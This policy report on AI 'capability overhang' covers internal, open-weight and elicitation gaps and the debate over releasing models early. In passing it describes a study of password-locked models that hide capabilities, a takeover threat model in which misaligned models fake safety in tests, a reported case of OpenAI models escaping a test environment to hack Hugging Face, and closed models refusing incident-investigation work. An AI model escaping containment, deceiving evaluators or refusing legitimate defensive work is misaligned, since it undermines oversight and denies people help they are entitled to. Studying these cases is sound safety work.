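# Capability overhang and sudden public discovery of AI advances

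## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is a gap between what AI systems can do and what the public knows about, has access to, or uses. People who write about AI policy use the term to explain why progress can look abrupt from outside. Abilities build up inside a company, or go unnoticed in a model people already have, until a product launch or news story makes them widely known. Some of these writers conclude that societies would cope better if they saw each advance sooner. Others respond that early release helps attackers before defenders are ready, or that discovery matters little because people take years to put a new tool to use.

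Jack Clark gave a clear early statement of the idea in March 2023, the week OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4. Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 321* (2023) that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He said that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew the extent of what it could do, and that people would find out together over the coming years. He expected the first applications to look dumb in hindsight and said the possible misuses were also unknown.

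A company may not know everything its own language model can do because of how such models are made. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody writes in the ability to translate a letter or find a bug. Developers test for abilities only after training, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez, Clark and colleagues, 2022) had already described the difficulty. Users can type anything, so an ability can stay unknown until somebody enters an input that reveals it. One of the paper's examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get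 it to discuss any subject, which gave them the full range of GPT-3 through a product that seemed to have one purpose.

### From spare hardware to unused ability

In AI forecasting, the word "overhang" first referred to hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* when discussing how fast AI might overtake people. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a world in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems exist before anyone develops the software. The owners of the first such system could copy it onto all the spare machines, and the world would go from no powerful AI to a great deal of it almost at once. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, the early systems would be costly and rare.

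Two years later, Andy Jones applied the idea to knowledge rather than machines. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) described a period in which people have long had the means to build transformative AI but have not done so because nobody has realised that it is possible. When someone does realise it, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital projects. Jones argued that these companies could fund a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3 as soon as their executives took the prospect seriously.

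By 2023 people were using even the hardware sense of the term in different ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that friends who were asked what the phrase meant gave different answers, and it advises people to define the phrase each time or drop it. Clark used the term differently again, for ability that had built up inside a finished model. Later uses put more emphasis on the user. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, speaks of a "model overhang" that, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, people will reduce through new prompting techniques, further training or simply the right use cases. These remedies address different problems, since a new prompting technique can draw out an ability nobody had seen, while a good use case may put an already known ability to work. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) measures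 the overhang against the value that people and businesses actually get from AI. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (2025) applies the word to expert programmers who cannot keep up with the tools on their own machines.

In all these uses, something builds up out of sight until a small trigger releases it. The uses differ in what builds up, and therefore in how to reduce it. For example, a company that releases a model it had withheld reduces the overhang in public access, but increases the overhang of abilities that people have not yet tried or put to use.

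### Five gaps under one name

There is no agreed way to separate these meanings, so this report uses its own five names, given below, to keep the arguments distinct. All five concern existing systems, not systems that somebody could build.

The internal-public gap is how far a developer's unreleased models are ahead of the best publicly available model. For example, OpenAI said that it held GPT-4 for half a year before launch while it studied the model's risks and refined it, and during that time the public had only weaker models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, cites that precedent and reports what participants expect to happen once models can do AI research themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are predictions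 from a small group, though many of its members are well placed to make them. The public can know about a model without having access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep their models closed, offering access but not the weights. The open-closed gap is how far the best publicly usable closed model leads the best open-weight model. In the same issue that discussed GPT-4, Clark described how Stanford researchers had made a model called Alpaca for about $600. They started from LLaMA, a Facebook model whose weights had leaked, and trained it on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.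 In blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Clark called the likeness superficial, and text-davinci-003 was already an old model, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4.

An elicitation gap consists of abilities that a model already has but that nobody has yet drawn out by prompting, tools or further training. CSET gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematical tasks without new training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) defines three related terms. A system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the capability, would make it do so. The capability is hidden from a particular party, such as the developer or an outside auditor,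 if such a prompt exists but that party does not know it. The paper's experiments deliberately create hidden capabilities by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

Their definition of possession excludes abilities that emerge only with further training. The elicitation gap includes them, so its size depends on how much access someone has to the model. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model and may find abilities that a customer who can only prompt a hosted service never will.

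The awareness gap concerns other abilities, which are on sale and well known to specialists but not to the wider public and its institutions. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. The model's stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024, so anyone who judged the field by it was about two years behind. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasted the voice mode's mistakes on easy questions with OpenAI's best coding model for paying users, which could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base.

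The use gap covers abilities that people know about but do not yet use. Even Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has missed a chance to use Claude. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reprints a post in which he recalls starting to track down a memory leak by hand while a colleague gave the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users, according to company counts reported by The Next Web (2026). That was under 1 percent of the more than a billion active users that OpenAI's models had at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. But most people have no code to write, so the low percentage partly reflects a lack of need and not only a failure to use the tool.

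In practice, it is hard to tell whether people who don't use a capability know about it. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the share of users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) on a given day had risen from 7 to 24 percent among paying Plus subscribers and from under 1 to 7 percent among free users. Willison (2025) took the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to switch away from the standard model. The figures don't show whether the rest were unaware of the better model or knew about it and did not bother to switch.

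### How a model reaches the public

Training comes first. It takes place inside the company and opens two gaps. An internal-public gap exists once the new model outperforms the best one available to the public from any company. An elicitation gap exists even for the developer, because nobody has tried the new model on more than a few tasks. Average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but individual abilities improve less smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, a version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time.

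Researchers disagree about what such leaps mean. CSET describes a Stanford paper showing that the models' ability to predict each digit had improved steadily, and that only the all-or-nothing score for a whole sum had jumped. This is a good reason not to treat the jump as a mystery, but it helps forecasters less, because the researchers found the smoother measure after the jump was known, and a nearly correct sum is of little use.

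Next the company's own staff test the model and work with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may put systems to internal use without a thorough assessment and learn what they can do along the way, though it concedes that outsiders can only speculate. Anthropic has since introduced a 24-hour review, which it carried out before using Mythos for wider internal tasks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Even so, the most worrying behaviour surfaced only later, in monitored internal use. At this stage, then, the elicitation gap narrows only for the developer, and the internal-public gap does not narrow. Regulators have trouble finding out what happens inside companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which oversight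 requires information that only oversight could compel companies to provide.

Companies then release most models as hosted services. The company runs the model on its own computers, customers send requests, and the company can filter those requests or cut a customer off. It may stage access, giving the model to chosen users first and to the public later or never. In 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The gap between internal and public capability closes early for such partners and at general release for everyone else. It reopens when the next model finishes training.

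A public release may not completely close the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it offers. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, partly because rivals can distil a publicly available model. Once a model is released, many users begin to probe it, which gradually narrows the elicitation gap. The awareness and use gaps open at the same time, because people can now overlook a model that is available to them or fail to use it. If the new model is closed and the best available, the open-closed gap also widens.

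A developer can instead publish the model's weights, either immediately or some time after a hosted release. If the model is better than earlier open ones, this narrows the open-closed gap, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. Outsiders can then retrain the model and look for abilities that the developer missed or had trained it not to show. Publishing the weights does much less to narrow the awareness gap, because the people who download them are mostly specialists.

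### The argument in four premises

The case for earlier exposure depends on what happens when people discover an overhang. A discovery shock is a sudden, widespread change in beliefs about what AI can do, together with the reactions that follow, such as a rush to sell shares or a hasty ban in schools.

1. AI capability grows out of public view.
2. It becomes known suddenly, in a discovery shock.
3. Sudden knowledge overwhelms institutions, which cannot adjust in the time they have.
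4. Earlier exposure would have let them prepare.

Premise 1 fails if outsiders can follow the progress of the most capable models, released or not. They might do so through published test results, or through the leaks and culture of boasting that interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned. The premise is also much weaker if internal models lead public ones by only a few weeks. The elicitation gap supports the premise, but only because developers haven't found the capabilities either and so cannot show them to the public.

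Surveys, forecasts or market prices that moved in small steps over many releases would be evidence against premise 2. It would be equally damaging to find that a real shock followed a product with no new ability, because people were reacting to a low price or an easier interface. In that case, capability may well have grown out of view and beliefs may well have jumped without one causing the other.

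It would count against premise 3 if institutions were disrupted but recovered within weeks, or if the harms were just as large when the public learned of an advance gradually. For example, a teacher who cannot tell a pupil's essay from a machine's has that problem even with a year's notice. CSET warns that sudden jumps in AI ability can leave no time for adequate safeguards, but premise 3 is about sudden jumps in public knowledge, so it needs separate evidence.

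Premise 4 is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. The closest thing to a test is to compare institutions that had early warning with similar ones that had none. The premise would be weaker if the institutions with warning did nothing with the time or fared no better, or if early exposure equipped attackers sooner than it prepared anyone else. The premise also depends on what "exposure" means. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* asks companies, among other things, how their internal models score on public benchmarks and how far those models' abilities diverge from those of public models. The answers would inform people without giving anyone access to the models, so a reader could accept premise 4 for that kind of disclosure and reject it for release.

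## The case for showing the public each advance early

The best-known defence of early release is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI planned to deploy increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and to gain experience of running each one in the real world. In this practice, called iterative deployment, a developer releases each model to the public so that both society and the developer can learn from it before the next one.

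OpenAI argued for early release partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which it said made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. A company that kept its models private until it had worked out how people would misuse them, or which jobs they would change, would be guessing. If it released a weak model, it could see what happened and correct its mistakes while their consequences were still small.

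OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulation. If a developer improves its models steadily for three years and releases one every six months, a school encounters the first model while it still makes obvious errors, and may have changed its exams once or twice before a really good one arrives. If the developer releases only the final model, on the same date, the school has to make all those changes at once. On this view, discovery shocks come from large jumps between the models the public sees, even when the underlying progress is steady.

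A regular timetable does not guarantee small steps, though. According to the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, if companies keep releasing models at the same rate while their research speeds up, each release brings a bigger jump. Progress would feel continuous to staff, who work with every intermediate version, but discontinuous to everyone else. A company that began to make a year's progress in six months would have to release twice as often to keep the steps the same size. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, criticised OpenAI on similar grounds in an interview with Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's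 new systems might differ a lot from what it had deployed before.

### OpenAI's position from 2023 to 2026

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to a belief about how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If progress works that way, people can only rehearse for the leap, and they have reason to treat today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case the current model is the best guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning depends on how closely each model resembles the next, and OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are not definitive for future ones.

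In April 2026, Sam Altman kept the strategy but widened its purpose. In the 2023 version, early exposure was mainly meant to let people get used to AI and write rules for it, and now it was also meant to prompt work on defenses. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability, and that no single company can ensure a good outcome. It says that if models made it easier to create a new pathogen, society would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models got better at hacking, people would need to quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

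OpenAI never promised to release everything. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if releases came to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In 2025 it foresaw limiting some models to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Altman could imagine periods of trading some of users' freedom for more resilience. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 was consistent with this doctrine, especially since, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the model went public about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it was working with the US government on the model's cybersecurity risks.

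The doctrine also suits a company that sells access to its models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out. OpenAI's own claim that its releases have gone well is therefore rather weak evidence, though its commercial interest doesn't refute the doctrine.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into gibberish in longer pieces. The company withheld the full model, citing fears of misuse. In a 2025 document, OpenAI attributed this decision to an older way of thinking, in which people who expected a sudden leap treated a weak model with "outsized caution". Someone who was there has objected to that account.

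Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. According to Nolan, he replied that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for its caution. Brundage said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

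Documents from the time support his account of the sequence of events. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, describes the release of versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI was still holding back the largest version, with 1,558 million, while it and its partners studied what the model could do. In research from Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's better articles. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s.

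OpenAI planned to release the largest version within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to. Its report on the policy, *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman, 2019), says the intervals between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. A company that releases one model, watches how people use it and then decides about the next is practising iterative deployment, even if it doesn't use the term. The documents can't show what everyone at OpenAI privately expected of AGI in 2019, and Brundage and the company give conflicting accounts.

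In a third, later account, Altman still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He thereby concedes some of the continuity that Brundage insisted on, but he does not answer Brundage's larger complaint. Brundage feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they may act on a concern, and otherwise "just keep shipping". Nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use GPT-2, so nobody had the hindsight that now makes this standard tempting. OpenAI got its evidence that the smaller versions did little harm by releasing them slowly and watching what happened.

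Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has also revisited the decision. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) highlighted Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of timing it correctly. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

GPT-2's release combined gradual exposure with withholding, which matters for the argument about overhangs. The public learned what the model could do in February and received it in stages over the following months. OpenAI had limited control over the timing. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the slow release depended partly on other people's restraint.

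### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, defended a different kind of openness in 2023. The centre's evaluation team tested how well language models worked as agents, which pursue a goal over a series of steps, and had to decide how much to publish. Some people who worried about AI risk feared that publishing the results would attract investment and speed up research. Christiano wanted the team to share its test tasks, results and frank descriptions of what particular agents did well and badly. He accepted that this might increase investment but thought it would still significantly reduce risk.

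Christiano began with how much harm the extra speed would do. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in making agents out of them, and if agents mattered for performance, the result would be a massive overhang. This report calls this an elicitation gap, since a little more money could make existing models far more capable. Christiano called such neglected work "dry tinder". When the incentives rose, people would invest heavily and make all the easy improvements in a rush. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for the rush.

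He guessed that if work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, it will slow later progress by about half a day, because the easy improvements will already have been made. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also thought a day later on was worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more, because once AI systems are very powerful, researchers can study the dangerous behaviour itself and many more people will be working on it.

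If *r* is the share of the day that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a present one, then speeding up by a day loses one present day and returns the equivalent of *rv*, for a net gain of *rv* − 1. Christiano's central guesses are *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, which give a net gain of 0. The other columns below use his range for *r*. The last row doubles *v* again, in line with his view that the value of a day for policy work had more than doubled in a few years and would double several more times.

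| Value of a later day (*v*) | Nothing comes back (*r* = 0) | Half comes back (*r* = 0.5) | Most comes back (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

So the trade roughly breaks even on his central guesses, and he described himself as ambivalent about speeding up agents for its own sake. The calculation is sensitive to *r*, and the half day was a guess about one neglected field. Christiano noted that *r* has to average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings the outcome a day closer. It should be below average, and therefore negative, in fields that already attract heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023, but they are now among the leading companies' main products. Anyone who repeats the calculation today should use a smaller *r*, and might well find that extra speed does more harm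 than good.

Christiano thought the larger benefit of publishing was better understanding of AI systems, so his case did not rest on the break-even. Developers who underestimate their own systems will spend too little on security, since arguments for security depend on how much harm a stolen model could do. Governments react to evidence of dangerous abilities. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and as a "wild guess" he put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration.

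No measurement supports those figures, and he said his post was not a complete or convincing argument. But he denied that secrecy was the safe default. He expected most of the risk over the following few years to come from AI taking humanity by surprise, and he thought trying to limit public understanding could easily end in catastrophe.

### Delaying release without slowing internal use

Christiano wrote about outsiders' knowledge of models that already existed. The AI Futures Project is more concerned about models that outsiders don't have. The group makes forecasts and is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. In mid-2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos from general release and the US government had restricted other models. The group's *Beware delaying public deployment* warned that such delays could do harm by widening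 the gap between the AI that companies have internally and the AI available to the public. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo write the blog that carried the post, according to the newsletter directory Reletter (*AI Futures Research Notes*).

In the sequence this argument considers, a company finishes a model and uses it internally for AI research. The model helps the company build a more capable successor, which the company eventually releases. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so after release. Otherwise, the company uses it internally and the cycle repeats. Since the catastrophe would come after a public release, it seems natural to test models just before release and hold back any that fail.

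The AI Futures Project thinks that waiting to test a model until just before its release is too late. When a model does the research to build its successor, the successor's goals depend on that model, so a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could pass on its aims long before anyone considered a release. A system able to take over might also be able to appear safe in tests. Even if testers became suspicious, competition and the system's usefulness would push the company to release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already made the more general argument that an AI model can do damage while only the company's own staff use it, unlike cars and children's toys, which suit testing before sale because the main danger is to the customer.

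Delaying public release does not slow a company's internal work. If a company finishes a new model every four months and releases each one eight months later, the public is two models behind the staff. If each model also speeds up work on the next, the same eight-month delay produces a growing gap in ability. The AI Futures Project expects several harms from this. Capabilities may advance faster than society can understand and react to them, and a few people will have the best AI to themselves. Outsiders will also be unable to use better models for safety research, for working out what is true and for coordinating. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the crucial advances, which is one reason nobody acts effectively.

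The post therefore recommends that developers and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It criticises some safety laws on this ground, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they publicly release a frontier model. That criticism is less convincing than the rest of the post's argument. The report contains assessments of catastrophic risk, which is the kind of information Christiano wanted people to have, and it may be worth a short delay.

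The AI Futures Project concedes that holding back the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger of misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, it finds the effect unclear, because release also helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, it thinks delay would probably do harm. It also concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep the public permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. That would take great discipline and cost a lot of money, and if the public caught up in one jump, society would be less prepared than if the public had caught up in steps.

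One reader answered that the argument really implied delaying development and internal use. The AI Futures Project itself moved in that direction in August 2026, when its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed, among other options, that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, reversing the order on which the original worry depends. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap". To enforce the rule, auditors would have to inspect what models do inside a company and decide which of that work counts as AI research.

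*AI 2040*, the group's international plan, recommends limiting the gap between what AI companies' employees can use and what everyone else can. One critic outside the group expected the plan as a whole to destroy things they cared about, but welcomed this recommendation because they thought equal access would help people understand AI and would spread its benefits.

### Whether early release feeds a race

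Releasing a model publicly also helps competitors, who can distil it or use it to automate their own research. They may respond with a hurried release of their own. A policy of early release, which is meant to give society more time, could then leave it with less.

OpenAI has never claimed to have an answer that covers every case. In its 2023 plan, it listed an unsafe race among the things that could make it change course, and said that developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). His argument supports giving strong models to defenders, but only partly supports giving them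 to everyone.

Christiano replied more directly that the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard in 2023 that they were running short of chips, money and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. The people already scaling up AI also knew the models best and would learn much less from a published evaluation than politicians and the wider scientific community, whose reactions he thought depended more on clear evidence. He added that recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, and little from detailed knowledge of what models could do.

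This reply works for test results, since a rival can't distil a benchmark score, but it does not apply to the models themselves. The AI Futures Project, which defends release, says the biggest downside is plausibly that release speeds up rivals' research, which brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead. It guesses that the benefits are larger, and it suggests that companies could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. It does not estimate how well such blocks would work.

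The group's later proposals suggest how much early release could help competitors. The group put Chinese companies about four to eight months behind American ones. It estimated that they would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because so much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It treated this as a reason to slow the American frontier, which would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. That position is coherent, but it makes early release much more attractive as part of a general slowdown than as a policy for one company in a race.

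### Information and access

Christiano's argument does not require companies to let outsiders use their models. A developer could act on it by publishing detailed test results for a model it never releases.

Proposals from 2026 also treat information and access separately. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, a supporter of *AI 2040* lists transparent AI research as one principle and spreading AI broadly as another. Transparency lets outsiders see whether a company is doing something unsafe and what values it is putting into its models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* endorses this principle with the subtitle "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* more modestly asks companies to publish how far they have automated their own research, so that outside experts can model the trend. *How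 to pace the US frontier* adds safety incidents, how companies divide their computing power among uses, and whether they have trained their models to appear safer than they are.

The AI Futures Project doubts that informing the public about a model can fully replace releasing it. If it could, the case for early release would be much weaker, because the public could be warned without giving rivals or attackers the model. The project values full public deployment for revealing what AIs can really do and making society broadly aware of their abilities, and it guesses that access for a few chosen partners misses most of these benefits. OpenAI's 2023 argument also relied on people experiencing the technology personally.

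The reception of GPT-2 gives this doubt some support. OpenAI announced the model at once and let some news outlets try a demonstration. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that researchers who could not examine the full model disagreed over whether the company was being prudent or staging a publicity stunt. They argued more about how dangerous GPT-2 was than about what it could write, but outsiders have good reason to discount a company's description of its own product. Giving independent testers access to unreleased models could solve much of this problem without a public release.

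They could not remove all of it, since a developer and its testers can report only what they have found. Limited access can also slow the spread of a technique that people have already found. According to Christiano, staff at OpenAI discussed step-by-step reasoning before the company trained GPT-3, and outsiders independently discovered it several times within two months of the model's release. He took this to suggest that such ideas do not depend much on any one discoverer. But he thought the technique did not spread widely at first, partly because it did not yet work very well and partly because so few people had access to GPT-3.

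## The case for open weights as the means of exposure

The argument for open weights as a means of exposure is that people prepare better for a technology they can take apart and keep than for one they have only read about or rented. Independent testers can check a developer's description of an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and a company can change or retire a hosted model that people pay to use. Once a company publishes the weights, people don't need its permission to study the model or keep using it. An open model several months behind the frontier can still help people prepare, because many schools and hospitals haven't caught up with what the best models could do several months ago.

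Few advocates make this argument in full. Its strongest version combines points from people who disagree about whether companies should publish their weights.

### How a downloadable model could help people prepare

Outsiders may find abilities that an open model's developer missed, because they can retrain the model, remove its refusals or study its internal workings. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the safety measures on closed models can make some research impossible. They gave the example of a study that needed a model without filters because it simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech.

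An ability that outsiders draw out of an open model may also be present in stronger closed models. If so, the discovery is an early warning, and work on the weaker model would narrow the elicitation gap for stronger models that outsiders have never worked on. This depends on how similar the models are, and it fails for abilities that appear only in larger models. Outsiders may also need information about the training data, because without it they have trouble telling whether a model passed a test because it had already seen the answers.

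Officials can test an open model whenever they like. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the UK's AI Safety Institute had not received frontier models before their release, reportedly in part because companies found it hard to coordinate with institutes in several countries. In July 2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It had tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without using either developer's service. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times.

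Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applied this argument to models that outsiders can't test. Just after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few partners, he wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that strong open models close to Mythos's level made it easier to assess the danger. He thought the world could not keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

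Needing a developer's permission can hold back defenders as well as testers. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, an accident that Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated as a warning to defenders and policymakers. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable, two closed Anthropic models, to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains that this model ran on the company's own computers, so the logs, which contained stolen passwords, never left the premises. Anthropic could have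 prevented the refusals by giving vetted investigators a less restricted model, but keeping the logs on the premises required a model that Hugging Face could run itself.

Low prices could give more people first-hand experience of AI. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less, at the developers' advertised prices. A hospital that would never approve $12.50 per task for an experiment might approve $0.28. Anyone with the hardware can offer an open model as a service, so the developer doesn't control the price.

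The largest models are still expensive to run. Lambert guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end Nvidia chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. Most people will therefore use large open models through a hosted service, which for them will differ from other hosted products mainly in price. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose release preceded a fall in share prices in January 2025, is the best-known case of a cheap open model catching the public's attention.

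Institutions also have to plan for an open model because nobody can withdraw it. A school may hope that the company behind a hosted chatbot will stop it from writing essays, and a bank may hope that the company will cut off fraudsters. With an open model, both have to change their own practices. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think restrictions can delay access to powerful AI by a few months at most, so governments should spend the time and money on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They expect a government that relies mainly on restriction to suffer greater damage "when the dam eventually breaks".

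Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from older software that finds security flaws automatically. For years these tools have worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's earlier transitions were rougher, and that 15-year-olds could at one time take down leading shopping sites. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing weak infrastructure.

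This is the weakest of the mechanisms, because institutions that need to plan often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues noted that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

### What advocates say about preparation

The best-known defences of open weights mostly rest on benefits other than preparing society for stronger models. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues named five: more people get to decide how a model should behave, innovation speeds up, science speeds up, outsiders can scrutinise models, and the market becomes less concentrated. They came closest to the preparation argument when they observed that outside scrutiny of digital technology has often revealed problems its developers missed. They also argued that if many products depend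 on one model, they may all fail together, and that open models could reduce this danger. The added variety would make society more resilient, but it wouldn't give anyone earlier warning.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, has a similar emphasis. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It is mostly about cheaper access, competition and customers' control over their own systems, but it also says that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that many teams can find and fix flaws in an open model. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) makes much the same case for defenders. Both arguments concern equipping security teams, who already know what AI can do, and don't show that the wider public would learn anything sooner. Many of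 the letter's signatories sell chips, computing or software to people who run open models.

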